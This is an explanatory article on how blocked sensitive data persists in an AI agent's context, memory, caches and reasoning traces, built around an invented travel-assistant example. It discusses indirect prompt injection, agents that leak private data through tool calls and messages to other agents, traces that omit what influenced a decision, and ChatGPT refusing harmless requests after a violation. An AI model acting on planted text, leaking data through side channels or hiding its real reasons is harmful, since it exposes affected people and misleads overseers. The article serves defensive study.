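# How sensitive material keeps influencing an AI agent after its output is blocked

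## What an output filter stops and what the agent keeps

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model and performing the actions specified in the model's output, such as opening a file, searching the web or sending an email. Companies give agents access to personnel files, customer records and inboxes, so an agent may read a sensitive item, meaning a fact, record or piece of text that it should not reveal or act on. The usual safeguard is an output filter, which stops or edits a message before its recipient sees it.

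An output filter that works as designed keeps one message from reaching one recipient. The agent keeps running, and the sensitive material is still in the text it will read at its next step, and often in several other places. The operator then has to decide whether the incident is over, and a log entry recording a successful block isn't enough to tell.

### How an agent works

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program therefore sends the standing instructions, every earlier message and every tool result again with each request, along with anything new. All the text the model reads to produce its next step is called the context.

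*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most popular agents share, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as its main case. The agent starts with its instructions and a list of tools, adds the user's request, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns text and, if an action is needed, one or more tool calls, which are structured requests naming a tool and its arguments. The agent adds the model's text to its stored state, runs the tools, adds their results, and calls the model again. In the paper's example, a user asks Codex to fix an error in a Python file. The model first requests the file's contents, then an edit to line 42, then a test run, each on a separate pass. The loop ends when the model returns text with no tool call, and the agent shows that text to the user only after the loop ends.

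The agent adds the model's response to its state before sending it to the user, so a filter on the final answer examines text that the agent has already stored.

Many models also write a reasoning trace, working text that comes before an answer or action, and this goes back into the loop too. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a request in which Codex sends the model's reasoning back to it with the tool call and the tool's result. The reasoning consists of a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. An operator who searches the request for a name or a diagnosis can't search the encrypted block.

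### Summaries, memory files and caches

An agent's context grows with every step. As it nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the agent performs compaction, replacing earlier turns with a summary that the model writes. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that deployed agents carry this summary forward, and that the next compaction works on text that already includes it. Compaction may therefore drop a sensitive item from the context, or preserve it in new words for the rest of the session. The full transcript usually stays in storage either way. Developers can also keep recent turns word for word, an option that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, and a sensitive item in those turns then survives intact. In OpenAI's version, the summary is an encrypted item that OpenAI says is not meant for people to interpret, so nobody outside the company can check it by reading it.

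Long-term memory carries information from one session to another. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool with which the model saves notes as files and looks through them before it starts a new task. Anthropic says Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information into these files, but it advises developers who want a stronger guarantee to strip such data out themselves. A derived record is a summary, plan, note or message that the agent produces after reading a sensitive item and that may carry its content.

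As a model processes text, it computes intermediate values, called key-value states, that let it refer back to earlier passages. OpenAI stores these values in a KV cache so that a later request with the same beginning need not repeat the work. The cache holds no text, but it can encode what the model read. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried deleting only the stretch of cache that corresponded to the sensitive text. The agent still leaked the item in as many as 93% of episodes in one test suite, and in 13% and 63% in the other two, because the model had computed the surrounding values while attending to the deleted stretch. The tests used small open models, so the rates may differ elsewhere, but the mechanism is general.

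That result mostly concerns people who run their own model servers. Customers of a commercial service cannot edit the cache and have little need to, since providers reuse cached values only when a new request begins with exactly the same text. Removing the item forces the model to recompute everything after it, although any later paraphrase of the item remains in the text. Cached values also expire. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company keeps them in memory for five minutes or an hour, depending on the setting, and then deletes them.

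Copies on disk last longer. Anthropic warns that Claude Code saves anything that passes through a tool in an unencrypted transcript on the user's machine, which it keeps for 30 days by default. The model does not normally read that file, but resuming an old session restores its full context, including the files the agent had read, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

### A blocked email at step 7

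In an invented example, a manager asks a company's AI agent to recommend two people from a team of five to spend two weeks at a client's plant in Osaka. The agent has access to personnel files because it needs passport expiry dates. At step 4 it opens a file that also records that one of the five, Karin Holt, has epilepsy. The human resources department is allowed to know this, but the manager, the travel desk and the company's other agents are not.

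At step 7 the assistant drafts an email to the travel desk that mentions the diagnosis, and a filter blocks it. The invented company has installed this filter only on the email tool, so it can't catch the diagnosis anywhere else. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a toolkit with two kinds of check. Output guardrails check the final answer before it leaves the system, and they run only for the agent that produces that answer. Tool guardrails check calls to the tools on which a developer has installed them. The assistant sends email through a tool call, so a check on the final answer would have missed this one.

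A blocked tool call can stay in the agent's context. According to Anthropic, when a developer's rule denies a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the assistant works this way and its developer has not cleaned up the turn, its context after step 7 contains the diagnosis at least twice, once in the file's contents and once in the draft email, which remains as the arguments of the failed call. The context also contains the rejection message. The email was not sent, but the model now has more text about the diagnosis in its context than it had at step 6.

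Five steps remain. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it. Only the compaction at step 10 removes anything, and only from the context.

| Step | What the assistant does | What could carry the diagnosis from here on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the manager's request | Nothing |
| 2 | Reads the team's calendar | Nothing |
| 3 | Lists the personnel folder | Nothing |
| 4 | Opens the file to check passports | The context, the KV cache and the transcript on disk |
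| 5 | Compares the five candidates | The reasoning trace and any ranking or plan |
| 6 | Looks up flights | The search settings (daytime flights only, for instance) and the results they produce |
| 7 | Drafts an email, which the filter blocks | The draft, and the rejection message if it repeats the reason |
| 8 | Searches the web for travel insurance | The query, the search provider's logs and the results |
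| 9 | Messages a second agent that books hotels | The message, and that agent's own context, transcript and memory |
| 10 | Compacts its context into a summary | The summary, in the original words or in others |
| 11 | Saves a note on the trip to long-term memory | The memory file, and every later session that reads it |
| 12 | Recommends two people to the manager | The stated reasons, or only the choice of names |

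Step 8 can undo the filter's work within seconds. If the assistant types "travel insurance epilepsy Japan" together with Karin's name, an outside company receives the health information that the filter kept from the travel desk. Bolin makes the general point that an agent's output extends beyond its message to the user, because its tool calls also have effects.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark that tracks private data through seven channels of an agent system, reports a real counterpart to step 9 from an audit of healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, which would have passed any review of its output, but its message delegating work to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. The defences surveyed in the paper, including commercial filters for personal data, mostly guard the system's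 boundary and do not inspect messages between agents inside it.

### Exposure, disclosure and residual influence

People often use "leak" for three conditions that can occur separately.

Exposure means the sensitive item is present somewhere in the agent's system. In the example it begins at step 4, before anything has visibly gone wrong, and it may be unavoidable. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat internal processing of private data as risky but necessary for useful work. The remedy is to find the copies and delete them or restrict access to them. Correcting the original is not enough. Anthropic notes that when someone edits a file Claude Code has already read, the copy in the conversation does not change. If human resources removes the diagnosis from Karin's file at step 8, the assistant keeps reading the old version.

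Disclosure means the item reaches someone or something not entitled to it. The filter prevented one disclosure at step 7. Cleaning the agent cannot undo a disclosure, because the recipient already has a copy. The company has to deal with the recipient, and may need to tell Karin what happened and ask the search provider to delete its logs. If a password leaked, the company has to issue a new one.

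Residual influence is any difference between what the agent does after the block and what it would have done had it never read the item. Suppose the assistant recommends two of Karin's colleagues at step 12 and gives their language skills as the reason. A filter would rightly pass the recommendation, because it contains no medical information. But if the assistant would otherwise have chosen Karin, she lost the trip because of her diagnosis. A reader can't tell from the recommendation whether this happened, since the assistant may have passed her over for another reason, such as an expired passport. Finding out requires comparing the assistant with an otherwise identical one that never saw the diagnosis.

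The benchmark's categories don't cover this case. El Yagoubi and colleagues separate internal exposure, "effective leakage" across a trust boundary, and real harm, which they define as an unauthorised party having obtained or exploited the data. These categories track where the data goes, and at step 12 no data moves. Yao and colleagues give direct evidence that this gap matters. Their agents read a user's preference against one of two nearly equivalent providers, then chose between the two after the user had revoked that preference. Agents that still held the preference avoided the provider in every episode without ever stating why, while agents that had never seen the preference avoided the same provider 32% of the time.

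Deleting copies does not reverse a choice the agent has already made. The remedy for residual influence is to redo the affected work without the item. One way to do this is replay, which means returning to a state saved before step 4 and running the later steps again. Where that is impractical, the company can have a person who has not read the file make the decision instead of the exposed agent.

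### Three origins of a sensitive item

In the example, the company supplied the item legitimately. Yao and colleagues mention related cases in which a user shares a home address and withdraws consent mid-session, or pastes a secret by accident. Such items are usually true, and some uses of them may be proper. Human resources might want the assistant to arrange a seat or a hotel near a hospital for Karin. Removing the item entirely could therefore damage the task, so the operator's main job is to decide who may receive it and which decisions it may influence. This can go wrong without anyone acting in bad faith. El Yagoubi and colleagues include a benign setting in their threat model, where violations come from misconfiguration, default settings or an over-helpful model.

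An outsider may instead have planted the text in a document or web page for the agent to read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The user may never have seen the text. Suppose the file at step 4 contained no diagnosis, but a rival for the trip had inserted a sentence stating that company insurance does not cover Karin in Japan. The rival would be content for everyone to read the sentence, since its purpose is to change what the assistant does. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the planted words does not prevent that. Since the agent has no proper use for the sentence, the operator can remove it and everything that depends on it without worrying about the task. But detectors often flag planted text only after the agent has worked it into its summaries and plans, according to Yao and colleagues, who regard such text as the common case.

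The model can also generate the sensitive item itself. Suppose no file mentions epilepsy, but the calendar at step 2 shows that Karin has had four neurology appointments since spring, and in its reasoning at step 5 the model concludes that she has epilepsy. Even if this is false, it enters the context in the same way as a tool result, and by step 10 a summary may record the guess as a fact. The operator has no source document to delete and no known phrase to search for. Rerunning the session may not help either. The method Yao and colleagues propose assumes that the item came from outside, through a user's message, a stored memory or a tool's result. An agent that starts again with the same calendar can draw the same conclusion, so the operator has to remove or restrict the appointments as well as the guess.

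## Handling the blocked turn

When the filter stops the email at step 7, the program that runs the assistant determines what text the model reads at step 8. Developers usually choose this behavior in advance, often by accepting a toolkit's default. The table shows the main options for the example assistant. All except ending the session leave the personnel file from step 4 in the context.

| Choice | What the model reads next | Main drawback |
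|---|---|---|
| Keep the turn | The file, the draft and the rejection message | Later checks may fire on the draft again |
| Delete the turn | The file | The model has no record of the block and may write the same email again |
| Replace the turn with a notice | The file and a short message about the block | A notice that gives the reason may name the diagnosis |
| Ask for a revision | The file, the draft and an instruction to change it | The new email may mention what the assistant took out |
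| Retry on another model | The same request, including the file | A second model, perhaps at another company, receives the file |
| End the session | Only the manager's request, if a new session starts from it | The assistant repeats its work and may open the same file |

A program can combine these choices, for instance by deleting the draft, leaving a notice and asking for a new email. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the programs that run agents, gives the rule that every tool call has exactly one result. A program that deletes the failed call should therefore also delete its result, the rejection message. If the program keeps both, it can still remove the diagnosis from the call's arguments.

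### What providers tell developers

Anthropic runs automatic checks on Claude's responses as they stream. When a check intervenes, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer must then reset the context by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the refusal, or by clearing the whole history, as Anthropic's sample code does. Anthropic warns that a program that continues without a reset will get further refusals.

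Anthropic also recommends sending a refused request to a different Claude model, since the same model will usually refuse it again. Its servers can do this automatically, so the user never sees a refusal. Retrying makes sense when the first check was oversensitive, but it would not protect Karin's diagnosis, because the second model would read the same file and could write the same email.

These rules are meant to enforce Anthropic's own policies and let the service respond again. A company's private filter for medical data does not produce this stop reason, and a reset that passes Anthropic's checks can still leave a sensitive item elsewhere in the history.

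An operator can also miss a refusal because it arrives as a successful response, which a monitor that counts only errors will not register. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, the refused turn ends and the session goes idle. The operator has to check both the stop reason and the refusal details there, because the stop reason can look like an ordinary end of turn and the details field can be empty.

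Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several companies, has an optional filter. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, when the filter blocks a user's input, Bedrock returns a preset message and discards the model's output. When the filter blocks a response, Bedrock replaces it with the preset message or masks the sensitive words. An application that stores only what Bedrock returns therefore never stores the blocked response.

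That protection has a large gap for agents. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the filter does not examine tool results or the arguments of tool calls when a developer attaches it to Bedrock's conversation interface. In the example, it would have missed the diagnosis in both the tool result at step 4 and the tool call's arguments at step 7. A developer can also limit the filter to the newest message. Old material then mostly stops triggering blocks, but the model still reads it.

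Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents that works with Bedrock, edits the history instead. According to Strands Agents' *Guardrails*, it overwrites the user's message by default after a block, so that the old message doesn't cause later questions to be blocked too. It can also overwrite the model's output, but only if the developer turns that setting on. The default suits cases where the user typed something forbidden, but in the example the manager's request was harmless and the model wrote the offending text.

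Blocking can create new copies of the item. Bedrock gives the same stop reason for blocked and masked responses, so a developer has to turn on a trace to tell them apart, and the trace contains the original values. AWS advises developers to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it out of ordinary logs. Blocked content can also appear as plain text in Bedrock's invocation logs unless the developer disables those logs, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. In Strands Agents, the record of a redacted output may include the original. An operator looking for copies after an incident has to search the filter's records too.

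### Tools that run before the check finishes

OpenAI's Agents SDK can check the user's request before or while the model works on it. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the check runs alongside the model by default to save time, so the agent may already have used tools when the request fails the check. Developers can change one setting to make the model wait for the check to finish. When a request fails, the SDK raises an error and halts the run, and the developer's code has to deal with anything the tools have already done.

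Checks on individual tools allow a softer response. A check that runs before the tool can skip the call and give the model a message instead. A check that runs afterwards can replace the tool's output with a message, but by then the tool has acted. If step 8's web search had a check that ran afterwards, the company could hide the results from the model, but the query would already have reached the search provider. Tool checks do not cover OpenAI's hosted tools or its built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files.

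For actions with side effects, OpenAI suggests pausing the run until a person approves or rejects the action. The program then resumes the same run from its saved state. This prevents the action from running before the person decides, but a rejection does not by itself remove sensitive material from the context.

Joshi gives two options for handling a reply that a provider's safety check has refused. The program can show the provider's raw text, which is simple but misleading, or it can keep the refused reply's text, run none of its tool calls, and ask the model once to continue without the refused part. For replies that a content filter stops, Joshi describes asking again up to five times, with growing delays, and withdrawing blocked text that came without a tool call. In every case, the program should never present the refused reply as an answer or run calls that have not started, and it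 should tell the model which calls did run.

The last requirement is easy to break, because many programs save time by starting simple reads before the model has finished its reply. Joshi describes a failure in which the provider refuses the reply after a read has run, and the program sends the model a false message that the read did not happen. If the read had opened Karin's file, an investigator relying on that message would conclude that nothing had been exposed. A program might also class a web search as a harmless read because it changes nothing, although the query can disclose the diagnosis.

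Joshi based the catalogue on building one such program and testing ten others by hand. Joshi's own program failed part of this test because, on one route, it reported a refusal as an empty response and asked the model again. The advice also concerns reliability more than privacy. Keeping the refused text helps the model resume its work, but in the example that text is the draft email containing the diagnosis. A developer handling private data should follow the rules on tool calls and discard the refused text.

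### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Anthropic's warning and the Strands default are both based on the assumption that old material can get new requests blocked. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) measured an effect of this kind in ChatGPT's web interface, which was running GPT-5.1 during the test in November 2025. In 30 sessions, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photo from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused, and then also refused to generate a clean recreation of the room. DeVilling then asked for four unrelated images (a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup) and a Python function for calculating mortgage payments. Ten control sessions contained only the five unrelated requests.

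ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 image requests that followed the violation and none of the 40 in the control sessions. It wrote the Python function every time. The refusals did not become rarer during the sessions, the longest of which lasted about nine minutes. DeVilling found no way to restore image generation except starting a new conversation.

DeVilling offers two explanations that call for different remedies. ChatGPT may flag the whole session after a copyright violation, in which case deleting the offending turn would not help. Or the image filter may read the entire conversation, and then deleting the turn should work. The four images that got through fit the second explanation better, since a flag should have blocked them all, but DeVilling tested neither remedy. The control sessions had no photo, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the refusals from that of the photo.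 The experiment also covers only one product, as it worked a year ago.

An operator who sees a string of refusals after a block should try the same requests in a fresh session. If the requests succeed there, the refusals result from the earlier violation and are not new incidents.

### What agents do after a blocked action

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tracked agents after a block to see how each task ended. They used AttriGuard, a defence against planted instructions that tests whether an agent would still make a proposed tool call if outside text had less control over the agent. They ran 14 tasks under three conditions, five times each with AttriGuard on and five times each with it off, for 420 runs in total. In one condition, outside text conflicted with the user's instruction.

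In that condition, the number of runs ending in the unauthorised result under study fell from 17 of 70 without AttriGuard to 2 of 70 with it. AttriGuard blocked 13 calls that would have led to that result, and in 12 of those cases the agent later reached the result the user had authorised. It also blocked nine calls that the user had authorised, and none of those nine runs reached the authorised result.

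Agents usually recovered from a correct block but never from a mistaken one. The counts are small and come from repeated runs of a few tasks, but they give some reason to let an agent continue after a correctly blocked injection, and a strong reason to review blocks for mistakes. An operator who checks only for leaks would record the nine mistaken blocks as successes.

Planted text may still influence an agent that reaches the right result. The agent may pay the right person but copy the planted sentence into its notes, and a summary that includes a blocked action can lead the agent to try it again later.

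Ahad and colleagues also found that the way a defence blocks content can weaken its next check. In the version of AttriGuard they tested, when the defence returned only empty tool results, the next set of tool calls could skip the usual check. Of 168 consequential calls in the defended runs, 18 went through unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised result. The researchers attribute this flaw to that version and do not claim that other defences share it. Joshi recommends that a program never give the model an empty tool result, because the model may mistake it for a failure. Replacing the blocked content with a short sentence deals with both problems.

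### Revisions that reveal what was removed

Asking the agent to fix its draft carries a different risk, which is that the agent may repeat the sensitive material when it explains the fix. In *Nothing to See Here*, Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) describe a user who asked an assistant to remove a password from some code before sharing it. The assistant removed the password and then repeated it in a comment explaining the change. Zhang et al. call such a statement a revision trace.

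Across three public collections of chatbot conversations, 2,363 of the replies to 26,753 revision requests (8.8%) contained a trace. In the largest collection, traces appeared in 36.8% of replies when the user withdrew an item and in 5.4% when the user replaced it with something else.

The researchers then built a benchmark of 100 writing tasks, each with a chat version and an agent version, and ran six models on it. In the main test, the user asked the model to include an item in a document meant for someone else and later withdrew the item. The finished reply mentioned the edit in 56.9% of chat cases and 50.3% of agent cases. A second model that saw only the reply recovered the withdrawn item in about 13% of cases. The blocked email is most like another test, in which the model added the item unprompted and the user asked for its removal. Replies mentioned the edit about as often in that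 test, but the second model recovered the item only 6.0% to 6.5% of the time.

Some of these traces come from the wording of the request alone. When the user's last message told the model to leave out an item that nobody had asked for earlier, 48.7% of replies contained a trace of it. Requesting the item and then withdrawing the request raised the trace rate to 64.6% and the recovery rate from 5.9% to 14.7%.

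Most traces were in the model's remarks before or after the document. Only 4.6% of chat replies and 13.8% of agent replies had one in the document itself. A program can therefore remove much of the risk by sending the document without the remarks, which cut recovery to 0.6% in chat and 2.9% in the agent version. Warning the model that the recipient would see its whole reply worked less well, reducing traces from 59.8% to 36.4% in a comparison of four models. A filter that deleted sentences about the edit cut recovery to 1.3% and 3.1%, but it relied on a list of names for the withdrawn item, so it suits cases where the operator already knows what the item is.

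At step 7, an instruction to remove Karin's epilepsy from the email would put the diagnosis into the context again. It might also lead the model to write "I removed the medical detail" in the email, which would reveal to the travel desk that there is one. OpenAI's sample code has a better message for a blocked secret, an instruction to remove secrets without repeating them, but this is still a request for removal. The findings of Zhang and colleagues suggest deleting the draft and requesting a new email with only names, dates and flight numbers. They did not test emails that a filter had blocked, so this is an inference from how the models responded to users.

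### When dropping the assistant's turns is enough

A developer can go further and delete everything the assistant has written. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research, examines this method as a way to correct misunderstandings. A model that misreads a request tends to repeat the error even after the user corrects it, because its earlier messages are still in the context.

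Dropping those messages works when the user's messages contain everything needed for the task. It raised accuracy from 56.1% to 69.2% on one set of database questions that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. It failed in a simulated telecom support service, where the agent had to diagnose faults with tools. Three models completed 68% to 79% of the tasks when they had the full history, but none after the messages were dropped. The deletion also removed the tool results, and the agents repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps.

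AgentWatcher, a defence that Ahad and colleagues also tested, makes a similar deletion. When it flags a tool call, it cancels the call and removes earlier tool results before the agent continues. AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but the agents' task success rate also fell, from 60% to 28%. The comparison does not show how much of the drop in task success came from the deletions and how much from false alarms.

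Dropping the assistant's turns is enough only if the user's messages fully specify the task and do not contain the sensitive item. A chatbot that inserts a guess about a guest's health into a birthday speech may meet both conditions. The travel assistant does not, because the manager's request contains no passport dates or flight times. If the program deletes the tool results, the assistant has to look up the dates and times again and will probably reopen Karin's file, but keeping the results would also keep the file. The company needs a more selective method, such as rolling back to the step where the assistant read the item.

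*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes a compromise. A separate model writes a new task description from the user's messages alone and checks the assistant's work against it. The program then restarts the conversation from the description and the work that passed. In one test, this removed a planted false statement from 123 of 126 conversations, but it also discarded nearly everything else the assistant had written, including correct and useful material. In the telecom service, it avoided the collapse to zero but did no better than leaving the history alone.

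The separate model had to be prevented from seeing the assistant's messages. When it could see them while writing the task description, accuracy on maths problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% the assistant achieved with no intervention. On coding problems, accuracy fell from 53% to 11%. Each figure comes from a single run. Telling the model to rely only on what the user had asked for did not restore the lost accuracy. The experiments measured errors, not leaks, but they are a reason not to let the exposed agent, or a reviewer that has read the whole session, write the notice that replaces a blocked turn. A fixed message that the developer wrote in advance cannot contain anything from the session.

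## Checking the reasoning trace

At step 5, two steps before the filter blocked its email, the travel assistant used its reasoning trace to compare the five candidates. If the trace mentions Karin's epilepsy, it contains another copy of the diagnosis, which someone may read in a log, a debugging screen or a progress display. The trace is also part of the model's context at later steps, so the diagnosis can remain there after the company removes the personnel file.

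Operators also read traces to find out what affected a decision. A trace that mentions the sensitive item is useful for this, but a trace that omits it is much weaker evidence than it seems that the item had no effect.

### Which services feed old reasoning back to the model

While an agent works on a request, all three large providers expect its program to send the reasoning back. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer must return Claude's reasoning unchanged with each tool result so that the model can continue where it stopped. OpenAI gives similar instructions, and Gemini 3 models reject a tool result that arrives without the encrypted reasoning, according to Google's *Thought Signatures*. A turn here runs from the user's request to the final reply, however many tools the agent calls in between, so all twelve steps of the example belong to one turn. At step 8, the model can still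 read what it wrote at step 5.

The services differ in what they do by default when the manager sends a second request, as the table shows. The defaults for Anthropic and OpenAI are as of November 2026, and those for Google are as of June 2026, before Gemini 4.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns stays in the context | Only the current turn's reasoning stays | How a developer can clear old reasoning |
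|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Older Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | A context-editing setting |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 models | Models released before GPT-5.6 | A setting that limits the model to the current turn |
| Gemini | 3.5 Flash and later, if the program sends the reasoning back | Earlier models | Deleting old reasoning from the history |

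Newer models keep more of their reasoning, so a company that upgrades its model without changing any code may extend an exposure from one request to a whole conversation. For OpenAI models that the table doesn't cover, the operator can check a field in each response that shows which of the two modes the model used.

As with OpenAI's models, the operator can't read Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic offers a summary written by a different model, and on its newer models it provides that summary only if the developer asks for it. The full reasoning travels in an encrypted field, and Anthropic's servers restore it for the next request. Deleting the word "epilepsy" from the readable summary would therefore not remove the word from the model's context. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that reasoning can contain private information that someone inspecting a transcript would not see.

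### When removing the file leaves the reasoning behind

If the company replaces the personnel file in the assistant's history with a version that omits the diagnosis, the next request to Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected reasoning dropped instead. This is because Anthropic checks that everything before a block of reasoning is the same as when the model wrote that reasoning. For four other recent Claude models, Anthropic applies the check only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic introduced the check to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train rival models, but it also helps with containment, since the reasoning that followed the file is removed along with the file's old text.

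OpenAI applies a similar check from GPT-6.2 onward, but it treats edits and deletions differently. When a developer edits an earlier tool result, the service drops the reasoning that came after it. Deleting the whole result does not by itself have that effect, so a developer who deletes the personnel file may leave behind reasoning that quotes it. Replacing the file's text with a short notice would clear both the text and the reasoning.

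Switching models can also drop the reasoning. On Anthropic's own service, switching from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 discards it because Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.2's reasoning, but switching from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 keeps it. OpenAI discards reasoning when a developer moves to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family. None of this removes the draft email, the search query or anything else the assistant wrote outside its reasoning.

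### How often private data reaches the trace

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how much private data models write into their reasoning. They invented 20 people, each with a profile of 26 facts, such as an age, a phone number or a health condition. They gave a model a profile and a scenario, such as booking a restaurant table, then asked for one of the facts. The model had to decide whether to share it. They instructed the model to use placeholders instead of real values in its reasoning.

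The eight reasoning models in the test mostly did not follow that instruction. Between 19% and 78% of their traces contained at least one real value, and for six of the models the figure was close to half. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, in 5% of its traces. The researchers examined 100 of the traces with leaks by hand and found that about three-quarters of the leaks simply restated a single fact, as when a model asked for the user's age began by writing it down.

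When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 175, the share of answers with no inappropriate disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12. A developer who raises an agent's reasoning setting and sees fewer blocked messages may therefore also be storing more private data in the logs.

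Some reasoning also ended up in the answers, in 5.55% of them on average and in 26.4% for the worst model. The researchers counted these cases by searching for typical opening words like "Okay" and "Alright", so the figures include reasoning that revealed nothing sensitive. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a user's age for a restaurant booking, then started reasoning again inside its answer and stated that the user was 41. An output filter can catch this kind of leak because the text is in the message it checks.

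Stray reasoning was also a minor cause of disclosure. Among 100 answers that leaked, it caused about 9% of the leaks, so a clean trace would not have prevented most of them. Misjudging what the situation called for caused about 40%.

An attacker can ask for the reasoning directly. The researchers added an instruction telling the model to repeat any text in its context that began like reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed at least one private fact that the same method had not revealed when aimed at the model's instructions, which contained the profile.

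### What anonymizing the trace costs

One possible remedy for leaks from the reasoning trace is to remove private data from it before the model answers. Green and colleagues paused each of eight models after its reasoning, had a second model replace every private value with a placeholder, and then let the first model finish. On average, the share of answers with no inappropriate disclosure rose by 3 points, but the proportion of appropriate facts that the models disclosed fell by 8 points. For four of the models, it fell by 12 points or more.

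For three of the eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, the cleaning had no effect on the privacy of the answers. The researchers explained the result for those two with a second experiment. They changed the wording of a fact in the reasoning, such as "Female" to "Woman", but left the profile unchanged, then recorded which word the model used in its answer. Most models favored the profile's wording, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ most strongly.

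Cleaning the trace is a poor first step while the source is still in the context, because the model can reread the source. For the travel assistant, the company should deal with the personnel file first and then with the reasoning, which may by then be the only place where the model can still read the diagnosis.

The tests used open models from 2025, and the trace experiments used single questions instead of long agent sessions. Today's models may be better at following instructions about their reasoning. But an operator should assume that a private record is in the trace until a check shows otherwise, especially if the task required the agent to think about it.

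### A password in the summary

Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* that the readable summaries are no safer than the full reasoning. They wrote 500 scenarios in which a model held confidential information and a password. The model was to reveal the information only to a user who supplied the password, and never to reveal the password itself.

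Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld both from all 500 users who asked directly without the right password. Yet the summaries of its reasoning, which Google's service returned with the answers, often contained the password. The paper shows the rate only in a chart. In one example, a user had forgotten the password for a campfire story. The model refused to tell the story, but the summary above the refusal included the password, "EnchantedEvening".

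Checking only the answers would have given this model a perfect score, even though its summary contained the password. If the chat window displays the model's thinking, the summary discloses the password to the unauthorized user. A summary stored in a log that only the security team can open is not a disclosure, but it is still another copy of the password to delete or restrict.

The same applies to status notes. Recent Claude models can write short notes between tool calls about what they have found and what they will do next. Anthropic intends these notes for the person watching the agent, and returns them in the same kind of block as the reasoning. If the travel assistant's screen shows them to the manager, a note after step 4 could reveal Karin's diagnosis three steps before the filter blocks anything. A company that displays reasoning summaries or status notes has to filter them like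 any other message.

### Leaks in the trace, the answer or both

The experiments described so far used secrets that were already written down. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied conclusions that the model has to piece together, like the assistant's guess from Karin's neurology appointments. In their illustration, an agent prepares an expense report from a bank statement, a calendar, a contact list and a search history. The records show that the user had lunch with a guest, that the guest is a recruiter for a competitor, and that the user searched for information about non-compete agreements. The agent infers that the user may be looking for a new job and says so in a report to the user's manager.

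The benchmark has 1,000 such tasks, all artificial, and the agent can complete every one without stating the sensitive conclusion. The researchers ran four models on them with reasoning switched off and then on. Reasoning reduced the share of answers that revealed the conclusion from 89.4% to 81.4% and left task completion unchanged at about 98%. But the conclusion also appeared in 82.4% of the reasoning traces, which exist only when reasoning is on. The tasks are designed to provoke leaks, so these rates are weak evidence of how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

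For someone investigating an incident, the more useful result is how the two kinds of leak overlapped across the 4,000 runs with reasoning on.

| | Answer leaked | Answer did not leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace leaked** | 2,855 | 440 |
| **Trace did not leak** | 402 | 303 |

An output filter would pass the 440 runs in the top right even though their traces contain the conclusion. The bottom row matters more for anyone who relies on reading traces. In 705 runs the trace did not reveal the conclusion, but in 402 of those (57%) the answer did, so a clean trace was a poor guide even to the model's own answer. Part of the reason may be that the researchers could examine only the reasoning text that each provider made available, which may have been incomplete.

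### Influence that the trace leaves out

The conclusion was at least explicit in those 402 answers. The recommendation at step 12 is a harder case, since the assistant may pass Karin over because of her diagnosis but give another reason. An operator might hope to find the real reason in the trace.

Researchers test whether a reasoning trace shows what influenced an answer by adding a hint to a question. If the model follows the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and found that the models often left the hint out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, for some kinds of hint in Anthropic's study, the models mentioned the hint in as few as 25% of the cases in which they followed it.

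Later work gives higher figures, but they depend heavily on how the traces are judged. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested models from several families. A Claude Sonnet model classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of cases, while an automated method that combined keyword matching with another model did so in 82.6%. The two differed by 43 percentage points on hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user. This suggests that two investigators could read the same trace and disagree about whether it acknowledges an influence.

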